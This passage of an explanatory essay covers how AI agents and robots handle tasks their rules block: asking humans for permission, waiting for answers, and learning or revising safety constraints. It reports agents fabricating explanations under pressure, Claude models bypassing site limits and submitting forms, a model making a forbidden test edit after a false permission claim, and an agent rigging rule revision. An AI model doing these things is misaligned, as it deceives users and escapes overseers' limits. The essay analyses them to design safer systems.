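The researchers then ran eight sessions of 60 turns under heavier pressure, and the agent fabricated in six of them. It fabricated in 14 of 240 turns across the four sessions where it had no data to share and could not leave its role, and in 71 of 240 across the four where every honest way out was blocked. In one reply, it blamed a delayed hand-off between the customer records and a "billing module", although its prompt mentioned no such module.

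The agent's habit of fabricating was hard to reverse. In six single trials, the researchers gave it the correct billing data partway through. The agent used the data when it had not yet fabricated anything, used it only partially after one fabrication, and ignored it in the four trials where it had already fabricated more than once.

This is evidence about one model from 2024 under extreme conditions. At levels below those where the agent began to fabricate, the prompts had also permitted it to offer plausible explanations and hinted that it might do so, so its inventions were not entirely spontaneous. The experiment still shows how rules can block a refusal as well as a task. If an agent is required to help but can't, and isn't allowed to say why, every truthful answer breaks a rule.

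A designer can avoid this by always permitting a truthful refusal. One variant of the experiment supports the idea. The agent for the bank's compliance department could say, in its formal style, that it was not authorised to comment. It did not fabricate at the level where the agents for the four other departments began to, but it did once every way of declining was ruled out.

Rodríguez and colleagues also propose that a system check before each reply whether the agent can satisfy all its rules together, and hand over to a human or a safe default if it cannot. They have not tested this. The product search already checks this for rules written as automata, but nobody has an exact automaton for an instruction such as "be helpful".

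### Agents that work around the restriction

When a task is blocked but physically possible, an agent can also finish it in a way it should not, instead of refusing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases of Claude models doing this on real websites. Some got around limits on data or tools, and others submitted forms they should not have.

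Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic classes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as given. Many cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. Cheng and colleagues could not observe such workarounds, because their agents had no way to succeed by breaking a restriction.

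An agent needs to identify which of its steps are irreversible. In one case, a model had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times by mistake because it expected another confirmation page.

Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. They are a collection of incidents, so they do not show how often agents behave this way. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations and added measures to detect and prevent such actions. According to Search Engine Journal, these measures blocked every reported case in the company's tests, though new cases are harder to block.

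The company is also repairing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. If a training task has no permitted solution and rewards only completion, a model can earn the reward only by getting around the restriction, and it learns nothing from stopping.

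## Asking a human to decide

Instead of refusing outright, the courier can wait at the dock and ask somebody for permission to break a rule, an explanation of what a rule means, or help changing the building so that it doesn't have to break one. Each request changes a different part of the product and may need a different person to answer, though designers can easily treat them all as a single call for help.

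| Request | Courier's question | Effect of a favourable answer | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | May I use the clean corridor without washing? | Suspends Rule A | This delivery |
| Meaning | Does the rule about clean areas cover corridors? | Replaces Rule A's automaton | All later tasks |
| Help | Can someone set up a wash station between the ward and the laboratory? | Adds a room and doors to the map | As long as the station is there |

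Confusing the requests causes errors on later deliveries. If the courier took a one-time permission as an explanation of Rule A, it would carry contamination through the corridor on every later trip. If it took an explanation as a one-time permission, it would ask the same question again the next day.

### Asking for a change in the world

A request for help has to be specific, because some help would be useless. For example, a wash station at the dock would not unblock the courier's task, because the courier would have to go back through the ward after washing. The station needs an exit that avoids the ward, as W had in the old building. Before it asks anyone to move equipment, the courier can check a proposal by adding the station to its map and repeating the search.

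*Seeing, Saying, Solving* (2025) gives an example of a specific request for help. A robot that can drive but can't move objects reports that a pallet is blocking an aisle, gives the location, and lists the abilities a helper would need, such as lifting. Other robots can then work out whether they can help.

Sometimes the agent needs a person to confirm a fact about the world. Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction*, consider tasks that a robot can complete in some environments but not in others. Their method works as follows:

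1. The robot adds what it can currently see to the specification and looks for a guaranteed strategy.
2. If there is none, it computes how the environment could defeat it.
3. It derives an assumption that would rule this out, and asks the user in ordinary language to confirm or reject it.
4. It adds the confirmed assumption and tries again, until it finds a strategy or the user has rejected every assumption.

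In the building where the door to the wash station might be permanently locked, the courier could ask at the dock whether the door is open. It could use a correct answer to decide whether to set out, and so avoid a wasted trip into the ward. In the building with no wash station, no assumption about the doors would help.

### What to tell the person

A good question names the blocking rules, lists each minimal correction and describes its consequences. It should also include the options that break no rule. In the new building, the courier could present these choices:

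| Choice | Route | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Rule A | D, I, K1, K2, L | A contaminated courier passes through both clean rooms, and again on its way back |
| Suspend Rule B | D, I, B, L | A contaminated courier crosses the lobby, and again on its way back |
| Set up a wash station between the ward and the laboratory | D, I, W, L | The courier breaks no rule, but the delivery has to wait for the station |
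| Cancel the delivery | none | The courier stays clean at the dock |

The search does not cover the return trip, so if someone suspended Rule B for only one crossing, the courier would deliver and then be stuck. It should therefore ask for Rule B to be suspended for both crossings, or ask the laboratory to disinfect it.

The wording has to suit the listener. A nurse who has never heard of "Rule A" needs to know that the rule keeps the courier out of clean areas until it has washed. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) used an online game to test how much this matters. Players followed requests written on behalf of a robot. In one task they had to connect two parts with invented names, such as "Vornak". "Expert" players saw labels on the parts, while "novices" did not.

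| Request contained | Expert success | Novice success |
|---|---|---|
| Part names only | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Names and visible features | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| Visible features only | 85.7% | 68.8% |

The writers chose their own wording, so part of the difference may reflect who wrote each request. Experts also succeeded more often than novices with requests written by three recent language models, in 73.9% of trials across all the tasks compared with 57.5%.

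A question is also only worth asking if its answer could change the plan. The courier can test this by repeating the search under each possible answer. Asking whether Rule A covers K1 would be pointless, because even if it doesn't, K2 still closes the route. Asking whether Rule A covers corridors in general could help, because a "no" could open the route.

Language-model agents are poor at choosing questions whose answers would change the plan. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested them on 43 planning tasks in which a person knew facts that were missing from the request and records. An optimization program determined which facts would change the best plan. The agents uncovered 39–52% of those facts, compared with 32–41% of similarly worded facts that would not change the plan.

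People often gave incomplete answers. In 79 sessions with 19 participants, 43% of the replies to an incorrect plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. An uncalibrated simulated user left it out only 7% of the time, so tests with simulated users can make asking look more effective than it is. An agent should therefore repeat its search after each answer and ask again if the task is still blocked.

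### Who may grant an exception

The person who wants the delivery may have no authority to suspend the rule that blocks it. Rule B came from the hospital, so the courier needs an answer from whoever is responsible for the lobby. Rule A is more complicated because the courier learned it from experience. Staff in the old building may be best able to explain what they were trying to teach it, but they may have no say over infection control in the new one. So the courier might have to ask one person what Rule A means and another for permission to break it.

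Engineers can prepare for this by recording who may suspend each rule and giving those people a way to reply that the courier can verify. A line in the task description saying "infection control has approved this" is weak evidence, because anyone who can write the task description can add it. Some rules may be *hard*, meaning that nobody may break them to complete the task, however important the task is. The courier can still ask what a hard rule means or ask for help complying with it, but it should not ask for permission to break it.

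A permission should also state which rule it suspends, for which trip and until when. The courier can then remove only that rule from the product, search again and keep its shield for the other rules. For example, if the hospital suspends Rule A for one delivery, the lobby stays closed to the courier.

### Waiting for an answer

While the agent waits for an answer, it should avoid any step that is irreversible or that only one of the possible answers would justify. The courier should stay out of the ward, but it can run other errands that its rules allow.

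Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share access to one busy person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it can request from the person or look for in existing records. They show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the answer may arrive while it works. An idle agent may be better off checking the records first.

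It can also make sense to keep looking after asking. When an agent has no other work and the person is unavailable, another search is worthwhile if

q(k) · (η + w/a) > c.

Here q(k) is the probability that the next search succeeds after k failures. Each search costs c, each period of delay costs w, and the person's time to answer costs η. The person is available in any period with probability a, so the expected wait is 1/a periods.

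In one example, η and w are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, so the agent searches again only if the probability of success is above about 0.033. The records contain the answer with probability 0.6, and if they do, each search has a 0.5 chance of finding it. The probability of success is 0.3 at first, 0.043 after four failures and 0.022 after five, so the agent stops after the fifth. For the courier, the records might be a log of earlier rulings on Rule A. If the courier finds the answer there, it can withdraw its question.

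Wang and colleagues assume that the person eventually answers and that every answer is correct, but real people may not respond at all. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 participants supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area while they also checked images of objects it had detected. One version of the robot asked for help whenever its progress fell below fixed thresholds. Another had learned from past missions to predict whether it could make progress alone and whether a person's help would be useful.

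Sessions with the learned version had fewer alerts than those with fixed thresholds, averaging 10.7 compared with 17.0, and explored more ground, 678 square metres compared with 596. Participants reported a lower workload. With the learned version, 63% of alerts led to an intervention followed by measurable progress, compared with 47% with fixed thresholds, but more than a third still did not.

An agent therefore needs a plan for when the human doesn't answer, and it should never treat silence as permission. The courier can set a time limit and refuse the task if no answer arrives by then. An agent that is already moving has to set the limit early enough to reach a safe stopping place. The autonomous car behind a badly parked vehicle can't wait in the traffic lane until its owner checks a phone.

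People can also answer some questions in advance. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025) lets users list acceptable substitutes and give each a penalty. In its example, a robot has to buy bread and ice cream at a supermarket. If that is impossible, it may buy the bread at a local bakery (penalty 5), buy the ice cream at the nearest shop (penalty 7), or leave out the ice cream (penalty 12). A hospital could similarly allow the courier to use the lobby at night. However, advance answers cover only conflicts somebody foresaw.

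### Learning which violations a person prefers

Many people would struggle to say how many times worse one violation is than another, but could judge a specific plan. Andersson and Dimarogonas (2018), in *Human in the Loop Least Violating Robot Control Synthesis*, use such judgements to choose between two kinds of violation. A plan can miss a deadline, or it can break a requirement that has no deadline, such as staying out of an area. Their *hybrid distance* combines the two:

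d_h = h · d_c + (1 − h) · d_d.

The continuous distance d_c is the total time by which the plan overruns its deadlines. The discrete distance d_d is the total time the plan spends breaking the other requirements. The weight h lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes lateness matter more.

The robot learns h in a loop:

1. It searches the product for the plan with the smallest hybrid distance, giving both kinds of violation equal weight at first.
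2. It shows the person the plan and its two distances.
3. The person approves the plan, asks for less lateness, asks for less of the other violation, or aborts.
4. If the person asked for a change, the robot raises or lowers h in small steps until the search produces a different plan, and then shows them that one. If h reaches the end of its range first, the robot has no better plan to offer.

If the person aborts, the robot asks for a new task.

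In one case study, a simulated robot had to reach an area marked b within 0.01 seconds and always avoid the areas marked a, but it could not do both. The loop produced three plans.

| Priority | h | Overrun, d_c | Time in a, d_d | Hybrid distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.036 | 0.064 |
| Staying out of a | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.055 |
| Arriving sooner | 0.55 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

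The table shows why the plan changes near h = 0.34. The equal-weight plan has a hybrid distance of 0.09h + 0.036(1 − h), and the plan that stays out of a has a distance of 0.16h. The two distances are equal when h is about 0.34, and below that the plan that stays out of a has the smaller one. Values of h outside the range from 0.34 to 0.55 produced no further plans. Building the product took 3 seconds and searching it took 47 milliseconds, so a person would barely have to wait for each new proposal, but Andersson and Dimarogonas report no trials with users.

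The courier would need a different version of the formula. Neither of its rules has a deadline, so violations of both would count towards d_d, and changing h could not favour one rule over the other. The hospital could multiply the number of rooms the courier enters in breach of Rule A by h, multiply the number in breach of Rule B by 1 − h, and add the results. On the way to the laboratory, the total would be 2h for the corridor route and 1 − h for the lobby route. At h = 0.5 these are 1 and 0.5, so the courier would propose the lobby, which has the lower total. If someone objected, it would lower h to below 1/3 and then propose the corridor.

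This loop has two weaknesses for asking about safety rules. It proposes a plan whenever the robot can physically reach the places it has to visit, even if the plan breaks a hard rule. And a person who finds every violation unacceptable has to abort.

It can also hide compromises. Suppose one plan has distances d_c = 10 and d_d = 0, another has 0 and 10, and a third has 6 and 6. The third plan's hybrid distance is always 6, while the lower of the other two plans' hybrid distances never exceeds 5, so the robot would never show the third plan, even to someone who would prefer it.

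### Advice for the people nearby

Sometimes a robot can't guarantee safety because of what people around it might do. Tumova and Dimarogonas (2015), in *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems*, compute the advice that would restore a safe strategy while restricting those people as little as possible. For example, an autonomous car can't avoid a pedestrian who jumps out right in front of it. Advising pedestrians never to cross the street would solve the problem, but advising them not to cross when a car is close would also solve it and restrict them less.

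Tumova and Dimarogonas model the situation as a game in which the robot and the person take turns. Their algorithm works backwards from the set of unsafe states, as in building a shield, but adds a state only if every move from it leads into the set. If the starting state ends up in the set, no advice can help. Otherwise, the algorithm advises against every human move that leads into the set. They prove that this basic advice is necessary and sufficient for safety.

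They measure how limiting advice is by the number of actions it rules out per human turn, averaged over the long run in the worst case. By this measure, the basic advice isn't always the least limiting. In one example, it rules out one action on nearly every turn, but ruling out one more action at the start leads the game into a branch that needs no further advice, so the long-run average falls to zero. The algorithm therefore also examines every way of adding restrictions to the basic advice and chooses the least limiting result.

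The basic restrictions are *hard advice*. If the person ignores them, a violation becomes unavoidable and the system stops immediately. The added restrictions are *soft advice*. If the person ignores one, the system switches to other advice that still keeps everyone safe.

The work is theoretical, and the number of combinations to examine can double with each additional action the advice might rule out. It also covers only safety, which the courier can already guarantee, so it would give the hospital's staff no useful information.

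*Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to robots that also have goals to reach. The robot first adapts to what the person is doing. It always warns against actions that would make its task impossible, but otherwise asks for cooperation only when the person gets in its way more often than a set threshold. It can also ask the person to do something, such as remove a block. If the courier's model included a nurse who could disinfect it in the ward, the courier could ask for that.

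In a simulated kitchen, the robot and a simulated person each had to keep making soup that matched a recipe the other did not know. When the recipes were the same, the robot never had to ask for anything. When no soup could satisfy both recipes, they took turns at a threshold of 0.07, and each got the right soup about half the time.

### Whether language-model agents ask

Many systems hand a decision to a person when the agent is unsure. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proposes that an agent should escalate when its estimated probability of being right falls below a threshold, and reports that models differ in how they behave. But uncertainty is the wrong trigger for a blocked task, because the courier can be certain that the lobby leads to the laboratory and still need permission to use it.

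Agents can also ask too much or too little. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measures both errors using precision, the share of an agent's questions that address a real obstacle, and recall, the share of obstacles that its questions resolve. Asking too little may be the more familiar problem. In earlier tests described in *AgentAbstain* (2026), language-model agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

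*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) studied what GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash do when the only way to finish a task is forbidden. Each of the seven software-repair tasks contained a bug the agent could fix and a test that no correct repair could pass, so the agent could make every test pass only by editing a protected test file. It could also ask for clarification, escalate to a human, refuse or stop.

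Zhang varied the instructions and the tools. A strict prompt put the tests outside the agent's scope. A prompt adapted from an existing benchmark also prohibited editing the tests, but instructed the agent to stop if it found a flawed one. "Open" tools let the agent run arbitrary commands, while "typed" tools limited it to a few fixed operations.

| Prompt and tools | Episodes in which Fable 5.1 escalated | Forbidden edits |
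|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt, open tools | 7 of 7 | 0 |
| Strict prompt, typed tools | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Benchmark prompt, typed tools | 0 of 7 | 0 |

These are the results without any message about permission or other agents' behaviour. The prompt and tools both changed between 7 of 7 and 0 of 7, but the middle row suggests that the prompt's wording caused the drop. Fable 5.1 respected the restriction throughout, and under the benchmark prompt it followed the instruction to stop. A hospital that wants its agents to ask for help should therefore tell them to ask, since an agent told only to stop may stop without asking.

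The samples are too small to estimate how often agents escalate in general, since each combination of model, prompt, tools and message had at most seven episodes, and some had only two. The other models escalated less consistently. With the strict prompt and open tools, GPT-5.6 Sol escalated in one of five episodes and Gemini 3.8 Flash in one of two. Zhang also told every agent at the start that the tests contained a contradiction, so the agents did not have to detect it themselves.

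In a few other runs, a false claim of permission led a model to make the forbidden edit, so an agent needs to check who granted a permission before acting on it.

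## Revising a learned rule that may be wrong

The courier inferred Rule A from feedback, so the rule may not be what its teachers meant. If staff in the old building only wanted to protect food, they never meant to close the clean corridor, and the courier can deliver through it without breaking any rule they intended. A revision would apply to every later errand, so a wrong revision can do more damage than a wrong permission for one errand.

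### Two rules that fit the same feedback

Suppose Rule A rests on two judgements by staff in the old building, who read short descriptions of imaginary trips and said whether each was safe. They marked "ward, then kitchen" unsafe and "ward, wash, corridor" safe. The courier's map has no kitchen, but a kitchen would have two labels, "clean" and "food", while the corridor has only "clean".

Rule A fits both judgements, but so does an alternative, the *food rule*, which forbids the courier from entering any food area after visiting the ward until it has washed. Its automaton is the same as Rule A's, except that "food" rather than "clean" leads from the contaminated state to the broken one.

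| Trip | Staff's judgement | Rule A | Food rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, then kitchen | unsafe | rejects | rejects |
| Ward, wash, corridor | safe | accepts | accepts |
| Ward, then corridor | not asked | rejects | accepts |

Without using the map, a computer can find the trip in the last row by combining the two rule automata and searching for the shortest trace that breaks exactly one of them. The label "ward" puts both automata in their contaminated states. Entering a clean room with no food then breaks Rule A but not the food rule. L\*LM uses the same kind of disagreement between automata to choose its questions.

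The answer would also change the plan. If staff say that "ward, then corridor" is safe, the courier can adopt the food rule and take the route D, I, K1, K2, L, which also complies with Rule B. Other rules fit the feedback too, such as one that bans the courier from food areas even after washing. The query doesn't distinguish that rule from the food rule, but both allow the courier to use the corridor, so it doesn't need to find out which is right until somebody sends it to a kitchen.

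### Why demonstrations make rules too broad

Other learners work from demonstrations, which show what an expert did without showing which alternatives were dangerous. In their 2017 work on the wet robot, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give each candidate rule a probability approximately proportional to

exp(n · D(p ‖ q)),

where n is the number of demonstrations, p is the share of them that satisfy the rule, and q is the probability that random actions would satisfy it. D measures how far p is from q, and a rule with p below q gets no credit. If every demonstration satisfies the rule, the score is simply (1/q)ⁿ. Of two such rules, the one that random behaviour breaks more often scores higher.

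Suppose the courier has ten recordings from the old building in which an expert goes from the dock to the ward and then to the wash station. A random move from the ward would use one of its four doors.

| Candidate rule | Doors from the ward that break it | q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food rule | none | 1 | 1 |
| Rule A | K1 | 3/4 | 18 |
| Until washed, enter only the ward and the dock | K1, B | 1/2 | 1,024 |

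The broadest rule easily ranks first, even though the expert may have chosen the wash station only because it is on a shortest route to the laboratory. A preference for simple rules can offset this advantage only if the broad rule is also the more complicated.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, showed how much the choice of tasks matters. Their method alternates between finding the behaviour that earns the most reward under the current constraint and choosing the constraint that penalises this behaviour most heavily compared with the expert's. The learned constraint should forbid high-reward behaviour that the expert avoided, but when it is learned from a single task, it tends to forbid every state the expert did not visit.

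The test used a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a maze in ten tasks with different starting points and goals. The robot could pass through walls but received a penalty for doing so, and the learner had to infer where the walls were from the expert's routes. When trained on one task, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training a separate constraint on each task and averaging the ten did not help. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks roughly recovered the real walls.

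*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) had already posed the problem of finding one constraint that many tasks share. Kim and colleagues add a guarantee that, with enough tasks, the learned constraint leads to nearly expert-level safety and reward on average across new tasks of the same kind. The guarantee assumes that the environment stays the same, so it would not cover the courier's move to a new building.

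A demonstration is most informative when the expert passes up a better option. In the old building, a trip from the ward to the laboratory gives no evidence of a rule about the corridor, because the corridor route is one move longer than the route through the wash station, and an expert would avoid it even if free to use it. On a trip from the ward to K2, however, the direct route (I, K1, K2) takes two moves, while the route through the wash station (I, W, L, K2) takes three. If the expert takes the longer route, a rule against entering the corridor unwashed is a likely explanation.

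Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, apply this reasoning to robots whose movements are hard to describe with equations. Their program learns a model of the movements from safe demonstrations, simulates similar behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treats that behaviour as forbidden. In simulated control tasks, it recovered constraints better than existing methods that learn from recorded data, and no robot had to act unsafely to provide examples.

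Excessive caution remains a problem for these methods. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) explicitly trades off conservative behaviour against high-reward behaviour that may include unsafe steps.

### What a rule absorbs from its teachers

A learned constraint can also include the physical limits of whoever gave the demonstrations. A driver who never hits a tree also never gets so close to it, at such a speed, that a crash is unavoidable. So safe demonstrations look the same whether the rule forbids only the crash or also every state that makes one unavoidable.

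Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that if the expert's behaviour covers all the safe states, an ideal learner recovers the backward reachable tube. This is the set of all states from which failure is inevitable, so it is larger than the set of failure states alone. A shield keeps an agent out of the same kind of set, but computes it for the agent's own abilities, while the learned constraint reflects the demonstrator's.

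They tested this with two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle. The agile car could change its speed and turn more sharply than the sluggish one. The learner produced a constraint for each car from about 200 demonstrations, and each constraint resembled that car's true backward reachable tube. The sluggish car's constraint was larger.

Qadri and colleagues then analysed what happens when another vehicle uses the constraint. An agile car with a sluggish car's constraint avoids places where it would be safe, and in some cases it may have no permitted way to complete its task. A constraint from a car agile enough to avoid every failure does not cause this problem, because it contains only the failures themselves.

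Suppose the courier learned to keep away from a staircase by watching a heavy trolley that needed two metres to stop. Even if the courier is light and can stop in half a metre, it would inherit a ban on any corridor that passes within two metres of the stairs. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning from several vehicles with different abilities and forbidding only what all the learned constraints forbid. They also suggest building constraints from features that do not depend on the vehicle. The courier's labels are of this kind, since whether a corridor is clean does not depend on which vehicle drives through it.

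Teachers can also pass on preferences unrelated to safety. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) consider people who agree about what is unsafe but want different things from a robot. They prove that if everyone dislikes danger strongly enough, a reward learned from unlimited comparisons ranks every safe behaviour above every unsafe one. But if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned ranking completely matches that group's ranking, including its preferences unrelated to safety.

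In one of their tests, everyone wanted a simulated robot to stay out of certain regions, but the majority, who supplied ten times as much data, preferred it to stand still, while the minority preferred it to move fast. The learned reward favoured safe behaviour but also standing still. A hospital could make a similar mistake if most of its feedback came from staff who found the courier noisy in the corridor.

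### The test a revision must pass

Any revised rule must still reject every trace that people marked unsafe. Deleting Rule A fails this test, because the courier could then go from the ward to the kitchen. Some of the small changes found by solving the Minimal Revision Problem also fail. Deleting ¬clean from the courier's automaton opens the corridor, but it also opens the kitchen, which has the same label. The food rule still rejects all of the marked traces.

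The check takes little computation because it only runs each marked trace through the new automaton. However, a bad revision can also pass. For example, a rule that forbids only the exact sequence "ward, kitchen" would let the courier go from the ward to the dock and then to the kitchen, still contaminated. The courier therefore needs more evidence to choose among the rules that pass.

Judgements that a trip was safe deserve less protection than judgements that a trip was unsafe. A revised rule that rejects a trip judged safe makes the courier too cautious, but not dangerous. A judgement that a trip was unsafe can be mistaken, but only a person with authority over the rule should withdraw it, because any revision could pass if the courier could discard such judgements itself.

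### When the assignment is evidence

Sometimes the task itself is a reason to doubt the rule. Suppose the courier has a belief of 0.90 that staff meant Rule A and 0.10 that they meant the food rule. Someone who knows the new building then asks for the delivery. If Rule A held, the task would be blocked, so this person would set it with a probability of only 0.2, perhaps through forgetfulness. If the food rule held, the person would set it with probability 1. By Bayes' rule, the courier's belief in Rule A falls to

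(0.90 × 0.2) / (0.90 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 1) = 0.18 / 0.28 ≈ 0.64.

If the person did not know that the wash station was missing, the assignment is not evidence about which rule is correct. They would have expected the courier to wash on the way, so they would have assigned the task under either rule. The assignment then has probability 1 under both rules, and the belief stays at 0.90.

The courier may not know which case it is in. If it considers them equally likely, the probability of the assignment under Rule A is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, and its belief in Rule A falls to 0.54/0.64, or about 0.84. It can learn more by telling the person that the wash station is missing. If they still want the delivery, they are now asking with that knowledge, and the belief can fall to 0.64.

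The courier could then put the separating query to a different member of staff, whose judgements are right nine times in ten.

| Evidence | Belief in Rule A |
|---|---|
| Before the assignment | 0.90 |
| Task set by someone who did not know W was missing | 0.90 |
| Task set by someone who may have known, at even odds | 0.84 |
| Task set by someone who knew | 0.64 |
| The same, and a colleague judges "ward, then corridor" unsafe | 0.94 |
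| The same, and a colleague judges "ward, then corridor" safe | 0.17 |

The result is sensitive to the 0.2 probability that the person would set a blocked task. If that probability were only 0.05, belief in the rule would fall to 0.31 instead of 0.64. A hospital could estimate the probability from records of how often its staff request deliveries that turn out to be blocked.

The courier must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If it treated three requests from one person as independent, its belief in Rule A would fall from 0.90 to 0.07, and anyone could get it to drop a rule by repeating a request. One person's repeated requests probably have the same cause, so the courier should count them as one piece of evidence.

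### Searching the candidates again

There are far too many possible automata to compare them all as we have compared Rule A and the food rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, describe a method that uses demonstrations to guide the search:

1. The program picks a small automaton that fits all the labelled traces it has so far.
2. It predicts how an agent would behave if that automaton described its task, and calculates how surprising the demonstrations would be.
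3. It finds a path that branches off from a demonstration and whose label, if reversed, would make the demonstrations less surprising.
4. It adds this path with the reversed label and returns to step 1.

As in L\*LM, a candidate scores better if it is small and makes the demonstrations unsurprising. The labels added in step 4 are guesses, so to avoid getting stuck on a wrong one, the program sometimes accepts a candidate with a worse score and regularly returns to one of the best sets of labels it has found.

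Engineers could re-examine Rule A by starting the program with recordings from the old building and the staff's two judgements. They would have to make the judgements permanent, because the original method starts without labels and can discard any that it adds. Every candidate would then pass the test for revisions.

If the recordings show an expert going from the ward to K2 by the longer route through the wash station, the program could label "ward, then corridor" unsafe, because the detour is surprising under the food rule. That label would eliminate the food rule. If the recordings show the expert taking the direct route through K1, the program could label that path safe and eliminate Rule A. If they contain only trips from the ward to the laboratory, the program cannot use them to decide between the rules, and the courier has to ask somebody.

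Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the search on the drying rule in an 8-by-8 grid. When the program was given the requirements that the robot recharge and avoid lava, it found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds from one unfinished demonstration. Without being given those requirements, it learned most of the task from two demonstrations. In both experiments, it found good candidates sooner than a program that tried automata in order of size. The runs took about six and nine minutes.

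The learned automata still differed from the true one in ways that demonstrations in the grid could not reveal. If a grid has no lava, for example, no demonstration in it can show that the robot should avoid lava. Developers can look for such gaps by testing a learned rule in new environments, as *ILCL* (2025) does by transferring temporal logic rules to randomly generated ones.

### When no candidate fits

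The learner may be unable to represent the true rule, a problem researchers call *hypothesis misspecification*. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that can detect this. In model predictive control (MPC), a robot plans a short way ahead, takes the first step and then plans again. The robot's safety constraint is a weighted sum of features, such as its position and speed, and the robot has to learn the weights.

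A person watches the robot and corrects its direction when it seems about to do something unsafe. Each correction rules out some of the possible weights. The robot then uses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. If there are r weights to learn, this choice guarantees that the next correction removes at least 1/r of the region's volume. If the initial range contains the right weights, the robot finds them within a number of corrections that can be calculated in advance.

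If the right weights are outside that range, the remaining region shrinks towards the edge of the range until it has no volume. The program therefore checks whether its final guess is very close to the edge and, if so, reports that the true constraint is probably not among its hypotheses.

Xie and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum with a hidden limit on 0.6 times its angle plus 1 times its angular velocity. When the initial range contained both weights, the program learned them within 17 simulated corrections in each of ten runs. In another test, the range stopped at 0.8, which excluded the true weight of 1. The guesses moved towards the edge of the range, and the program stopped after the seventh correction.

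The check can raise a false alarm if the right weights lie near the edge. It also relies on people's corrections pointing in a safe direction on average, because bad corrections could rule out the right weights.

Automata need a different check, because a large enough automaton can memorise any finite list of consistent judgements. Suppose staff say that "ward, then corridor" is safe at night but unsafe during the day. The courier's labels do not include the time, so the same trace is judged both safe and unsafe, and no automaton fits. A less obvious warning sign is that the smallest automaton that fits keeps growing with each new judgement. The courier should then keep Rule A and report the problem, so that engineers can add a label such as "night".

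### A motive to find the rule mistaken

One objection to letting an agent revise its rules is that an agent rewarded for completing tasks benefits from concluding that a rule in its way is mistaken. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses a general version of this problem, in which an agent learns its objective while pursuing it.

In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking is worth 10 to a child who should be a banker, and medicine is worth 1 to a child who should be a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the higher-value objective by asking the mother, instead of learning what the objective should be.

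Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change what it learns on average. They call it *uninfluenceable* if what the agent learns depends only on facts about the world, which its actions can reveal but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's victory instead. White and black each still have a probability of one half of being the rewarded side, so the process is unriggable, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

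If the courier applies Bayes' rule correctly, it cannot expect its colleague's answer to lower its belief in Rule A on average. With a belief of 0.64, it should expect the answer "safe" with probability 0.39, which would lower its belief to 0.17, and "unsafe" with probability 0.61, which would raise it to 0.94. The average is 0.39 × 0.17 + 0.61 × 0.94, or about 0.64 again. But the courier could rig the process by treating someone who calls every trip safe as a reliable judge, or by asking until it heard "safe" and ignoring the other answers.

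Language models can show a similar bias when they interpret instructions. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to behave in particular ways, such as preferring larger delayed payoffs to smaller immediate ones, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training progressed, the model followed the principles less often and increasingly misinterpreted them or played them down in its reasoning. This happened with both harmful requests and harmless choices about payoffs. The model is old and the researchers created the conflict deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often current agents do this.

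Armstrong and colleagues propose a "counterfactual" method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. It uses what the agent would have learned by following a fixed policy, so the agent's actual choices can't affect the result. For the courier, engineers could approximate this by deciding in advance whom it asks, how it words the query and how much weight each answer gets. They could also have a separate program, one that isn't rewarded for deliveries, update the belief.

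As a further safeguard, the hospital can let the courier propose revisions but not adopt them. The shield would enforce Rule A until a person with authority over it had seen the proposed rule, the test result and every answer the courier received, including the unfavourable ones.

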